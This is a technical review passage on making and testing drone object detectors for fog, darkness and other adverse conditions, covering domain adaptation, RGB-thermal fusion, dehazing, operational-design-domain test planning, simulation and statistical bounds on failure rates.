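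New camera angles were less useful for VisDrone than new object movement. Many of its images were taken with the camera pointing steeply down, and a virtual camera that circles such a scene can pass through the ground. Clips with a moving camera gave 31.1, slightly less than the 31.3 from clips with moving objects. The camera-motion model took about 238 seconds to make a clip on an Nvidia L40S graphics card, while the object-motion model took 18. Making five clips for each of the 6,471 images would take about 89 days on one card with the camera-motion model and 7 days with the object-motion model.

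SAM 2 sometimes loses very small objects, which leaves them without a box in the generated frames. Training then penalises the detector for finding them. These results show the value of more varied data when data are scarce, but not whether the detector would work better in a new city, because the test images come from the same datasets as the training images.

### Learning from unlabelled images

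Domain adaptation trains a detector for a new condition, such as haze, using unlabelled images of that condition. A common method uses two copies of the detector, called the teacher and the student. The teacher, already trained on labelled clear images, predicts boxes in the unlabelled hazy ones. Software discards the boxes below a confidence threshold and treats the rest as correct labels, known as pseudo-labels. The student trains on these, usually alongside the labelled clear images. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's, typically as a running average, and the cycle repeats.

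Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching in adverse scenes*, applied this method to HazyDet. Their system, SF-TMAT, sets a separate threshold for each class, because a threshold suited to common, easily recognised cars could discard nearly every bus. If m is the mean confidence for a class and v is the variance, the threshold moves towards

0.5√m − 0.2v

within fixed limits. Suppose the teacher finds four possible buses with confidences of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The formula gives 0.36, so the student trains on three of them. A higher variance lowers the threshold, which lets in more uncertain boxes, but variance can never lower the formula's result by more than 0.05.

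A wrong label can reinforce itself in this cycle. If the teacher marks a foggy skip as a car with a confidence of 0.6, the student learns that such shapes are cars. The teacher is then updated from the student's weights and may mark the next skip with a confidence of 0.7. Rising confidence therefore isn't evidence that the labels are improving. Missing labels do similar harm. When the threshold removes a real truck, the student learns to treat that truck as background, and the teacher becomes less likely to find the next one. SF-TMAT partly counters this reinforcement by resetting some of the student's layers to their earlier weights during training. A developer can also label a few hundred of the new images by hand and check the pseudo-labels against them.

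On synthetic haze, SF-TMAT raised the mAP@0.5 of a detector trained only on clear images from 34.6 to 66.9. Most of the gain came without the teacher model, since a version that lacked it and learned partly by filling in masked parts of the hazy images' features reached 59.5. Replacing the adjustable threshold with a fixed one lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also report that SF-TMAT beats detectors trained on labelled hazy images, the best of which scored 65.0. But those detectors differ in design from the one SF-TMAT uses. A fair comparison would train SF-TMAT's detector on labelled hazy images, and the paper doesn't include that test.

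On 600 images of real fog, SF-TMAT scored 37.7, and four other adaptation methods scored between 35.5 and 37.3. The paper doesn't give the unadapted detector's score on these images, so it is unclear how much any of the methods helped. HazyDet's clear and synthetic hazy images also come in pairs that show the same scene, whereas on a real flight the place usually changes as well as the weather. The adapted detector needs no extra computation in flight, but someone must first collect images of the new condition to train it on.

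### What a thermal camera adds

In a thermal image, a warm person or a running engine stands out from cool ground even at night. The contrast disappears when an object and its background reach the same temperature. This is called thermal crossover, and it often happens around dawn and dusk. Fog droplets can also scatter heat radiation. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite reports that fog and light precipitation made both visual and thermal cameras less effective when drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport.

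In ATR-UMOD, the benchmark of paired colour and infrared drone images, Chen and colleagues found that each camera was better for some classes. YOLOv5s had an average precision of 83.3 for tank trucks in infrared and 18.2 in colour. For excavators, the figures were 12.0 in infrared and 47.5 in colour. Across all 11 classes, the two cameras were nearly equal, at 52.5 for infrared and 50.7 for colour.

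A fusion network combines the two. The simplest kind joins the features from both images and leaves the later layers to sort them out. Chen and colleagues' detector, PCDF, first weights the features according to the conditions. For each feature channel, a small network produces a score for colour, a, and a score for infrared, b, and the infrared weight is

exp(b) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

If a is 0 and b is 2, infrared gets a weight of 0.88 and colour gets 0.12. During training, written descriptions of the altitude, angle, time, weather, light and scene help the network learn how much weight to give each camera. In flight, it infers these conditions from the images.

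PCDF reached an mAP@0.5 of 63.1, against 58.4 for a baseline that only joined the features. A version that learned its weights without condition descriptions scored 60.5, so the descriptions account for a little over half of the improvement. However, five of the nine fusion detectors in the comparison scored below YOLOv5s with colour images alone, so adding a second camera doesn't guarantee a better detector.

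The next table compares PCDF with YOLOrs, the second-best fusion detector overall.

| Condition | YOLOrs | PCDF |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude up to 120 m | 61.8 | 67.0 |
| Altitude above 120 m | 48.3 | 50.3 |
| Camera pitch up to 30° | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| Camera pitch above 30° | 55.0 | 57.2 |
| Cloud | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Snow | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| Fog | 33.2 | 32.6 |
| Normal light | 56.9 | 60.6 |
| Dim light | 67.5 | 67.7 |
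| Near night | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| Night | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| Roads | 59.3 | 62.3 |
| Factories | 22.4 | 23.0 |

Weighting helped most at night and at low altitude. The two weights always add up to 1, so the network can rely more on infrared when the colour image is dark, but it can't reduce both weights when fog spoils both images. That may be one reason PCDF did no better than YOLOrs in fog. Results also differ more between roads and factories than between normal light and night. The groups contain different objects, so this difference can't be attributed entirely to the background, but some places clearly remain difficult even with a thermal camera.

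### Misaligned images and other sensors

Fusion works only if both images show an object in the same place. *Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (2026) reports that its drone's visible and thermal cameras differ substantially in resolution and field of view, so software must map one image onto the other. A delay between the cameras can also misalign the images. If the drone turns at 10 degrees per second and one camera captures its frame 30 milliseconds after the other, a focal length of 2000 pixels gives an offset of about 10 pixels, the full width of a person seen from 100 metres. *LER-YOLO* (2026), which concerns cameras that look for drones, notes that an offset of a few pixels can separate the two responses to a tiny target. Chen and colleagues aligned the ATR-UMOD images in space and time beforehand, so scores will probably be lower on a drone with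 poorer alignment.

Late fusion can tolerate misalignment by running a separate detector on each image and merging the boxes afterwards. *Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026), another study of cameras that look for drones, found that early fusion detected drones better in aligned images, but recommends late fusion where the sensors or frames don't line up. Late fusion requires two detectors to run on every frame. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) instead proposes one method that aligns the images before fusing them and another that weights each camera by its estimated reliability.

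The evidence for other sensors on drones is thinner. The lidar fog result that Levy Birkental and colleagues cite comes from road vehicles. Synthetic fog lowered the score of a combined lidar and camera detector by 42.67 points, and training on mixed clear and foggy data recovered 26.72 of them. Lidar can itself fail on drones, as the false altitude readings on Amazon's MK30 showed. Radar works in darkness and penetrates most fog, and event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel, have little motion blur. These physical advantages don't show how well a drone would detect a distant person or cable.

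### Why a clearer picture can be worse for a detector

Dehazing software tries to undo the scattering equation. If it knows the fog's brightness A and the transmitted share t, it can calculate the clear image:

J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t

In the earlier example, where t was 0.135, fog cut the difference between a car and the road from 76 brightness steps to 10. Dividing by 0.135 restores the 76 steps but also multiplies sensor noise by 7.4, so noise of 2 steps becomes 15. The car stands out from the noise no better than before. Neural dehazers smooth away much of this noise to make the picture look better, but they may also smooth away a 10-pixel person. They can also leave artificial textures that resemble objects.

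A dehazer also has to estimate t, and its assumptions can fail in aerial images. The dark channel prior, a classic method, assumes that almost every small patch of a clear image contains a pixel that is dark in at least one colour channel. A white van roof breaks this assumption, so the method can treat it as haze and darken it.

Feng and colleagues tested dehazers in front of a Faster R-CNN trained only on clear drone images. Most dehazers improved image quality only slightly, and they often failed to improve detection or even reduced it, especially in real fog. A few, such as RIDCP, improved detection significantly, but none matched a detector trained directly on hazy images. Higher image-quality scores didn't reliably mean better detection. In tests on the same dataset, *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) found that two dehazers left haze or unstable textures and lowered average precision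 by 3 to 8 points. The choice of dehazer mattered much less once the detector had trained on dehazed images, which suggests unfamiliar artefacts cause part of the harm.

*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) compared dehazing images with training the detector on foggy ones, for cameras that look for drones. Training with fog gave the most consistent improvement, while dehazing helped most when the detector had been trained only on clear images. Dehazing is therefore most useful to an operator who can't retrain the detector, for example because a supplier controls it. It adds computation to every frame and should probably be off in clear air, where it can introduce false detections.

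### Have large pretrained models closed the gap?

Learning from huge collections of images and text did not make open-vocabulary detectors reliable on aerial images in one test. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five of them, without further training, on 3,592 satellite and low-altitude drone images with 80 classes of object. The best, OWLv2, found 24.7% of the objects, and 69% of its boxes were wrong. No other model found more than 7.3% of the objects.

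Grounding DINO missed objects partly because of the list of class names it was given. It found 0.3% of the objects when it had to choose among all 80 classes, and up to 3.9% when it received only the classes present in each image. Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between classes is the main bottleneck. But the model still missed at least 96% of objects when given the right names, so it must have another serious problem, most likely with how objects look from above. Adding "Aerial view of" to the prompts raised precision to 92.6%, but recall was only 2.3%.

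The benchmark is harsher than many drone missions. It has separate classes for "vehicle", "small car" and "passenger car", so a reasonable answer can count as an error. It also includes satellite images, in which many objects are tiny.

Model size doesn't explain the ranking. OWLv2 has 428 million parameters and LLMDet has 435 million, yet OWLv2 found more than three times as many objects. The models also differ in design and training data, so the test can't isolate the effect of scale. All five have fewer than half a billion parameters, so the test doesn't show how much better far larger models would do. But scale has not closed the gap among the models tested, and YOLO-World's low scores on overhead images, described earlier, are consistent with this.

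Some of these models are small enough to fit in the memory of a drone's computer. OWLv2's parameters need about 0.9 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and even the Jetson Orin Nano described in *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* has 8. Speed is a tighter limit than memory. Tsourveloudis lists 8.5 frames per second for OWLv2 and 3.2 for Grounding DINO, and a drone's computer would probably be slower than the hardware used to get those figures. Tsourveloudis lists 52.1 for YOLO-World, and *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* reports running a comparable model on a drone's Jetson Orin NX. But the models fast enough for continuous detection were among the weakest in the aerial test, with a recall of 2% or less.

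Larger models can run on board for slower tasks. *VLA-AN* (2025), a navigation system that takes camera images and instructions in everyday language, ran a compressed model with 7 billion parameters on an Orin NX at 0.110 seconds per token (a word or part of a word). A 20-token answer would take 2.2 seconds, during which a drone at 30 km/h flies 18 metres. That delay is acceptable for choosing where to search next but too long for avoiding a cable.

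### Which gains carry over to new conditions?

Most of the gains above come from tests on conditions the detector had already trained on, or close imitations of them. Fog training helped when the test fog was generated with the same formula, and ATR-UMOD's detectors had trained on night and fog images, although not of the same scenes. The best sign that training can help beyond the conditions it covers is that training on AOT-C corruptions improved all eight detectors on real flights.

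Gains from training can be narrow. SF-TMAT's haze training taught its detector little about snow on vehicles or views from very low altitude. In real images with both snow and fog, neither SF-TMAT nor the other adaptation methods in the comparison found the buses, apparently because snow had changed how the vehicles looked. SF-TMAT also failed at very low altitude, where the sides of vehicles are visible, because its training images were mostly taken from higher up.

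A thermal camera has an advantage in the dark whichever nights were in the training set, because it records heat. But the detector still has to recognise the patterns in the images, and Venkat and Anjali's results on HIT-UAV showed that a thermal detector can perform very poorly on recordings it has not trained on.

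## How should a detector be tested before it flies?

A benchmark score averages results over light, weather and terrain in the proportions its makers happened to film. An operator needs to know how well a detector will work on the planned flights, including those in rare conditions. A test programme can show this if it follows the operational design domain (ODD). The developer describes the ODD in measurable parameters and divides it into cells, then collects data, sets a requirement and reports results for each cell.

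### From parameters to cells

Every parameter in the operational design domain (ODD) needs a unit and a range. For example, "above 10,000 lux" is better than "good light" because a light meter can confirm it. Kaakai, Adibhatla, Pai and Escorihuela, who defined ODDs for aircraft in a 2023 paper, group the parameters into environmental ones such as dust and brightness, operational ones such as altitude and pitch, and the health of the system. System health is easy to forget, but if a drone will sometimes fly with a dirty lens, its tests need to include images taken through one.

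The table divides an invented ODD for a search drone.

| Parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 30–50 m (low) | 50–75 m (middle) | 75–100 m (high) |
| Light | above 10,000 lux (bright) | 1,000–10,000 lux (dull) | 10–1,000 lux (dusk) |
| Visibility | above 2 km (clear) | 500 m–2 km (hazy) | 200–500 m (foggy) |
| Terrain | field | rock | woodland edge |

Four parameters at three levels each give 3⁴, or 81, cells. A fifth parameter, such as camera angle, would make it 243. Some ODDs also contain combinations that can't occur. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of an aircraft standing still before take-off at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways.

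Testing one cell with a limited set of images assumes that the choice of values within the cell doesn't matter. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) takes this assumption, the "uniformity hypothesis", from ordinary software testing. Under it, a test of car brakes should give the same result at 3.1 km/h as at 4.9 km/h. For a detector, the assumption has to be about rates, so recall should be roughly constant across the cell. A person seen from 75 metres is a third wider in pixels than one seen from 100 metres, so the developer should compare recall in the upper and lower halves of the high band and split the band if the two differ.

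The test images should come from the camera, lens settings and compression that the drone will use. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends keeping the whole data acquisition chain as close as possible to the one used in operation. Even if images from another drone cover the required test conditions, they may reveal little about how the detector will perform on this one.

The requirement for a cell might be a recall of at least 90% at the confidence threshold used in flight, with no more than one false alarm per hundred frames. Each cell then gets a result of pass, fail or too little data. The number of examples a cell needs depends on the failure rate claimed, which the next section covers. A single average over all cells could hide a failure at dusk, because easy images from clear middays would raise the score.

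### Nine tests instead of 81

Pairwise testing takes less work because each pair of levels from different factors has to appear together in only one cell. Nine cells are enough for the search drone.

| Test | Altitude | Light | Visibility | Terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | bright | clear | field |
| 2 | low | dull | hazy | woodland edge |
| 3 | low | dusk | foggy | rock |
| 4 | middle | bright | hazy | rock |
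| 5 | middle | dull | foggy | field |
| 6 | middle | dusk | clear | woodland edge |
| 7 | high | bright | foggy | woodland edge |
| 8 | high | dull | clear | rock |
| 9 | high | dusk | hazy | field |

The nine tests include all 54 possible pairs of levels but only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three levels, and they leave 72 cells untested. One missing combination is high altitude at dusk in fog, when a person appears small, noisy and low in contrast in the image. Several kinds of damage together can do more harm than their separate effects predict, as the UAV-C tracking benchmark showed for rain, defocus and noise. Twenty-seven well-chosen tests would cover every combination of three levels. An option with fewer tests is to add the foggy dusk cells at high altitude by hand, one for each terrain, for a total of 12.

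The same counting can reveal gaps in the training data. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage, the proportion of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. If an operator's flight logs contain 50 of the 54 pairs and 8 of those 50 never appear in the training images, the set difference is 8/50, or 16%.

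A test set can cover every combination and still be unrepresentative. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the proportions of cats and dogs found in Germany, it is 90.7%.

The search drone has the same problem. A third of its pairwise tests are at dusk. If recall is 60% at dusk and 90% otherwise, average recall across the nine tests is 80%. An operator who flies at dusk 5% of the time should expect 88.5%, and a rescue team that does 60% of its searches at dusk, 72%.

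Wiesbrock concludes that test cases should appear in proportion to how often they occur, and that combinatorial tests are not valid without this information. Proportional sampling is right for predicting average performance, but it is unhelpful for finding dangerous combinations of conditions, because a condition that makes up 1% of flights would get only 10 of 1,000 test images. The developer can instead collect enough images for every combination, then weight the results using each operator's flight logs.

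### Who decides where the ODD ends?

Experts can write the ODD from requirements. Kaakai and colleagues start with the conditions in which the whole product must work and assign part of them to each subsystem, down to the learned model. In their example, a take-off function has to work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers restrict the model to altitudes above sea level because they have too little data from below it, and the rest of the system has to handle the lower airports. Experts can also get a limit wrong, as with the example's top speed of Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed during take-off.

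Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead derive the ODD from recorded conditions. Each recorded point xᵢ gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that point and falls with distance. The functions combine into one score:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

The method counts a condition x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold, which is set so that only a chosen share of held-out records, such as 10%, falls outside. In tests on data for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems with known ODDs, more than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid points for one system and 46% for the other, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of the ODD.

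An operational design domain (ODD) derived from recorded data shows where data are plentiful, not necessarily where flight is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it includes unsafe conditions if they were recorded and excludes valid ones if they were not. Recorded data can therefore help experts find combinations of conditions they overlooked, but can't replace their judgement about hazards.

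Either method becomes misleading if the developer sets the ODD's boundary after seeing the results. A developer whose detector fails in 20 of 81 cells could remove those cells and report that the detector meets the requirement throughout its ODD. Excluding certain altitudes is legitimate because the operator controls altitude. Excluding dusk or woodland is much less useful, because dusk may fall during a search and the missing person may be in woodland.

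Removing failed cells from the operational design domain (ODD) also favors cells that passed by luck. If true recall is 88% in every cell and each cell's test images contain 100 people, about a third of the cells will reach 90% by chance. An ODD made of only those cells would appear to meet a 90% requirement that the detector doesn't meet in any cell. The developer can guard against this by setting the ODD from the mission before testing, publishing the share of intended flights that each removed cell represents, and retesting the remaining cells on new data.

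### Hold out whole flights, places and seasons

Randomly splitting a drone video's frames between training and testing can inflate a detector's score, because neighbouring frames are almost the same picture. A drone flying at 10 metres per second and filming 30 frames a second moves 33 centimetres between frames. From 100 metres, with a focal length of 2000 pixels, this shifts the ground by about 7 pixels in the image. If 80% of frames go to training at random and 20% to testing, a test frame has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. The detector can then score well by memorising a particular bush or parked car. On HIT-UAV, Venkat and Anjali's detector lost more than half its recall when they held out whole recordings for testing.

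The developer should split the data by flight before cutting frames into tiles or making altered copies. Two flights over one field on the same afternoon still share the ground, the shadows and often the people, so some test sets should come from places that are absent from the training data. A detector trained on images from May to September also needs testing on images with bare trees, low sun and snow. With four sites, the developer can train on three, test on the fourth and repeat until each site has served as the test site. The developer should set the confidence threshold on separate held-out flights, because tuning it on the test set can inflate the test results.

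Test flights may be too similar to training flights, even when the two sets are kept separate. In *Archangel*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2022) filmed mannequins in 11 flight trials and used five for training and six for testing. Training on the mannequin images improved YOLOv5 detectors on the six test flights. But the detectors trained on the most mannequin images tended to do worse on flights over real people. The researchers attribute this to features specific to the mannequin dataset.

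### Corrupted images and metamorphic tests

Corruption benchmarks are the easiest way to screen detectors because they reuse labelled images. But their severity levels rarely correspond to real weather, so they can't show that a detector meets the requirement for foggy conditions.

A metamorphic test needs no labels. The tester makes a known change to the input and checks that the output changes only as it should. If the camera points straight down, turning the image by 90 degrees should turn the boxes by 90 degrees and change nothing else. Adding light haze should leave every box in place. The developer can therefore run such tests on hours of unlabelled video from the planned flying area.

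*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) introduced MetaOD, a tool that pastes an extra object into a photograph and checks that the detector still finds the others. It exposed tens of thousands of errors in commercial detection services, though not in drone images. In *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, Adigun and Eisele (2022) applied the idea to obstacle avoidance in simulated drones. They used one metamorphic relation for a single drone and one for several, and found weak spots in both the avoidance algorithm and its implementation. Lindvall and colleagues also tested in simulation, varying geometry and surroundings. Their study revealed collisions and perception failures, according to the summary in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025).

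These tests measure consistency, not accuracy, so a detector that never returns a box passes both the rotation test and the haze test. The expected relation can also be false. For example, dense fog may hide a car completely, so a detector that stops reporting the car is behaving reasonably, even though a drone that needs to avoid it is in danger.

### Simulation and the search for failures

Simulation can show what happens after a missed detection, because the flight software responds and the simulated drone moves. In the UAV Testing Competition, entrants place box-shaped obstacles in a 70-by-40-metre area and try to make a drone's avoidance software fly too close to them. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), which describes one entry, gives the limit as 1.5 metres. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) explains that the organisers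 also reward variety, so an entrant gains little by repeating the same near miss.

A simulated flight can take several minutes. At five minutes each, 100 flights in each of 81 cells would take 28 days on one computer. The entry therefore uses a simplified simulator, which is about ten times faster, to choose promising layouts to test in the full simulator.

Search methods use the results of earlier runs to choose harder ones. *GARL* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested drones that land on a printed marker. A genetic algorithm varied the weather, light and marker position by combining and altering the scenarios that had caused the most trouble. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, steered people, dogs and birds during each landing to hide the marker or hit the drone. A run counted as a violation if the drone hit something or landed more than 1.5 metres from the marker's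 centre. The table gives results for the most advanced landing system, with 400 runs per method on each map.

| Method | Violations, sports court | Runs to find ten | Violations, lawn | Runs to find ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARL | 20.60% | 42 | 17.11% | 76 |
| Genetic algorithm alone | 14.25% | 73 | 9.23% | 113 |
| Random scenarios | 9.37% | 205 | 8.52% | 112 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 2.25% | not reached | 2.13% | not reached |

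GARL found about twice as many violations as random testing. The paper's headline gain of 18.35 percentage points is over the offline reinforcement-learning method, which did worse than random testing. On the same map, GARL's gain over random testing was 11.23 points. These percentages don't estimate how often the drone would fail in service, because the search is designed to pick difficult scenarios.

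The study also shows why the ODD should include the background. On the court, replacing a conventional marker detector with a learned one cut the violation rate from 71.50% to 30.96%. On the plain lawn, the same change cut it only from 42.75% to 38.25%. The court has white lines, red areas and tree roots that can resemble a marker or distract from it, while most failures on the lawn were collisions.

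### Staged flights and silent trials

In a staged flight test, the team knows where every person or obstacle is and flies a planned pattern around them. Shen and colleagues filmed real people during 52 circular flights, at heights of 15 to 50 metres and radii of 20 to 50 metres, in 5-metre steps. The people stood, knelt or lay down, so the team could report accuracy for each pose and position. Detectors trained only on COCO did much better on standing people than on those lying down, probably because about 85% of the people in COCO are standing, so a search team would want pose as a fifth parameter.

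Testers need to define success as carefully as they plan the flights. *LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports an 80% success rate over 25 forest flights by a drone that used lidar instead of a camera. The drone avoided hitting a tree on only 13 of those flights (52%), so at least seven flights counted as successful included a collision.

Silent trials carry less risk. The detector runs during a flight and records its output, but a pilot or an older system controls the drone. A delivery company could test a new cable detector this way on routine flights and compare its output with a survey of the cables. Liang and colleagues ran a similar test. Their landing software detected obstacles and planned a path while the real drone hovered, and they checked the path for collisions without flying it.

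A silent trial can't show how the drone's response to the detector would have changed the next image. If the detector would have sent the drone left, for example, the recording doesn't include the view from there. Cautious pilots may also avoid the conditions that most need testing, so the team should record which cells the routine flights covered.

### Do simulated results predict real flight?

Schroder, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems*, tested a marker-landing drone in three stages. With all the software on a desktop computer, the simulated drone landed successfully in 84% of runs. With the landing software on a Jetson Nano, a small computer of the kind a drone carries, success fell to 72% and collisions rose from 3.33% to 14%. The simulated world was the same, but the small computer sometimes planned a path too late to avoid a newly discovered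 obstacle. (The published outcomes for this stage add up to only 92%, and the paper gives the number of scenarios as 100 in one place and 150 in another.)

In real flights the drone landed on average within 60 centimetres of the marker, compared with 25 centimetres in both simulated stages, even though the team had simplified the real scenarios to fit the available airspace. Schroder and colleagues blame mainly GPS error and wind. Their simulator, AirSim, was also used for GARL. Liang and colleagues note that it supplies exact positions and offers no way to add GPS error, so no number of simulated runs could have revealed the GPS problem.

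Other simulators have different gaps. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) reports that its simulation of a drone called Phoenix lacks a complete model of gusts and doesn't fully reproduce the effects of vibration, temperature or electromagnetic interference on the sensors. Gusts and vibration would matter to a detector because both can blur the image.

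Reproducing a simulated failure in flight is limited evidence that the simulation was accurate, because the trigger may differ. Liang and colleagues reproduced four of their five types of failure with a real drone or its sensors, leaving out collisions with fixed objects for safety. In simulation, the drone mistook a patch of ground and a different marker for its target. In the real test, it mistook a person in a black hoodie for the marker. Both tests produced false detections, so the simulation revealed a real type of weakness, but not what would trigger it in the real test.

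In the HazyDet results described earlier, scores in synthetic haze were close to those in real fog for cars but far from them for buses.

A developer can measure the gap between simulation and reality by flying a sample of the simulated cells. If the detector passes 15 of 20 cells in simulation and then fails 3 of those 15 in real flights, one in five of the simulated passes is wrong. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) proposes a finer comparison for small drones, correlating the recorded course of a simulated flight with that of a real one. Each simulated scenario also needs several runs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that a simulator can give different outcomes for the same scenario. If only one simulated run is compared with one real run, this variation could look like a difference between simulation and reality.

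### Label errors and scoring by consequence

Errors in the hand-drawn boxes limit how accurately any image test can measure a detector. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 people and annotators overlook 50. The detector finds 855 of the 950 labelled people, a recall of 90%. The overlooked people are probably small or faint, so the detector might find only 10 of them. Its true recall is then 86.5%, and the evaluator wrongly counts those 10 correct boxes as false alarms. Annotators can also label things that aren't people. If 1% of the labels mark rocks, a perfect detector appears to miss 1% of people, so the test can't confirm a lower miss rate.

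A person who reviews every disagreement between the detector and the labels will catch many errors, but not the people whom both the detector and the original annotator missed. A second annotator who works without seeing the first one's boxes will find some of them. Staged flights offer a better check, because the team can record each person's position on the ground instead of having to find them in the image.

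Even with perfect labels, mAP gives every object of a class the same weight, regardless of how much missing it matters. Two of the landing systems that Schroder and colleagues tested in simulation missed the marker at nearly the same rate (2.67% and 2.00%) but landed successfully in 42% and 84% of runs, respectively. Both used the same type of marker detector, and most of the difference in landing success came from mapping and path planning, so comparing miss rates alone would not have revealed it.

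A score based on consequences counts events that matter to the mission. For a search, this could be the share of people the detector never boxes during an entire pass. For a landing-site detector, it could be the share of unsafe sites it accepts. In the detect-and-avoid example earlier, the drone needed 8.4 seconds to confirm an aircraft and move out of its way, which is 504 metres at a closing speed of 60 metres per second. The test should count the encounters in which steady detection begins less than 8.4 seconds before the collision would occur. A detector could raise its average precision by finding more aircraft at two kilometres and still fail this test because of a long gap in detection at 600 metres.

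Consequence scores depend on the rest of the drone, so a better path planner can make a poor detector look safe. The detector's weakness may reappear when the operator changes the planner. The developer should therefore report recall and false alarms for each cell alongside the mission results, to show whether the detector is at fault.

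## How much testing supports a claimed failure rate?

A test without failures only puts an upper limit on a detector's plausible failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of independent trials. Drone videos contain far fewer independent trials than frames, so a test with many frames may support a much weaker claim than its size suggests.

### Frames, encounters and flights

A trial can be a frame, an encounter with another aircraft or a whole flight, and the failure rate depends on which is used. Suppose a team flies 200 encounters of 100 frames each, and the detector misses the other aircraft in 400 of the 20,000 frames, or 2%. If every encounter has two scattered misses, the tracker bridges them all and no encounter fails. If the misses instead fill four whole encounters, 2% of encounters fail, and an operator who meets another aircraft once in 500 flights would expect one failure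 in 25,000 flights.

The developer should therefore choose the unit before the test. For detect and avoid, the encounter is usually the best choice, because the risk of collision depends on the whole sequence of frames. A rate per flight rises when the operator moves to busier airspace, even if the detector works as well as before.

### The bound from a test without failures

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

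(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A detector whose true failure rate is at or above this bound would complete n trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. Supporting a bound of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, and supporting one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Any failures raise the number of trials needed. The table uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events.

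| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials for a bound of 1 in 1,000 | Trials for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,740 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 | 1,700,000 |

A good detector can easily fail such a test. If the true rate is one in 2,000, half the rate the developer wants to rule out, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials is 78%. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the chance is still 26%. A developer who expects a few failures should plan a longer test that allows for them.

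The developer also has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose the developer stops after 3,000 trials if there are no failures, but continues to 4,740 if there is one. A detector with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has a second way to pass. If the developer retrains the detector after a failure, the count has to start again, since the earlier trials tested a different model.

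The same reasoning gives the sample size for each cell of the search drone's ODD, where the detector had to find at least 90% of people. Finding 29 out of 29 people would support that claim with 95% confidence. If the cell has 100 people, the detector has to find at least 96. Finding 92 is above the 90% requirement, but 100 people are too few to support the claim at that rate. Testing 100 people in each of 81 cells takes 8,100 independent sightings.

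### When 100,000 frames are worth 990

As described earlier, failures in frames from the same flight are correlated. Let ρ be the correlation between failures in any two frames of a flight. It is 0 if the frames are independent, and 1 if all the frames of a flight succeed or fail together. For m frames from one flight, the variance of the measured failure rate is

p(1 − p)/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets shows how much correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the total number of frames n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would be equally informative:

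n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between frames of the same flight is 0.1, 100 flights of 1,000 frames each give about as much information as 990 independent frames. If the detector makes no errors in any of the 100,000 frames, the upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, rather than the 0.003% that would apply if all the frames were independent. At this correlation, if a detector misses 1% of frames overall and has missed one frame of a flight, the chance that it also misses any other given frame of that flight is 10.9%.

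Recording 1,000 frames per flight instead of 100 raises the effective sample size only from 917 to 990, and no frame rate can raise it above 1,000 (the number of flights divided by ρ). Doubling the number of flights doubles the effective sample size.

The developer can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, and has to use earlier tests instead. The formula also assumes that every pair of frames in a flight is equally correlated, but neighbouring frames are usually more alike than distant ones. A cautious developer can avoid both problems by counting each flight as one trial. A hundred flights without a missed frame then give a bound of 3%, whatever the correlation within flights. This still assumes that the flights are independent, which is doubtful if they all took place at one site in the same week.

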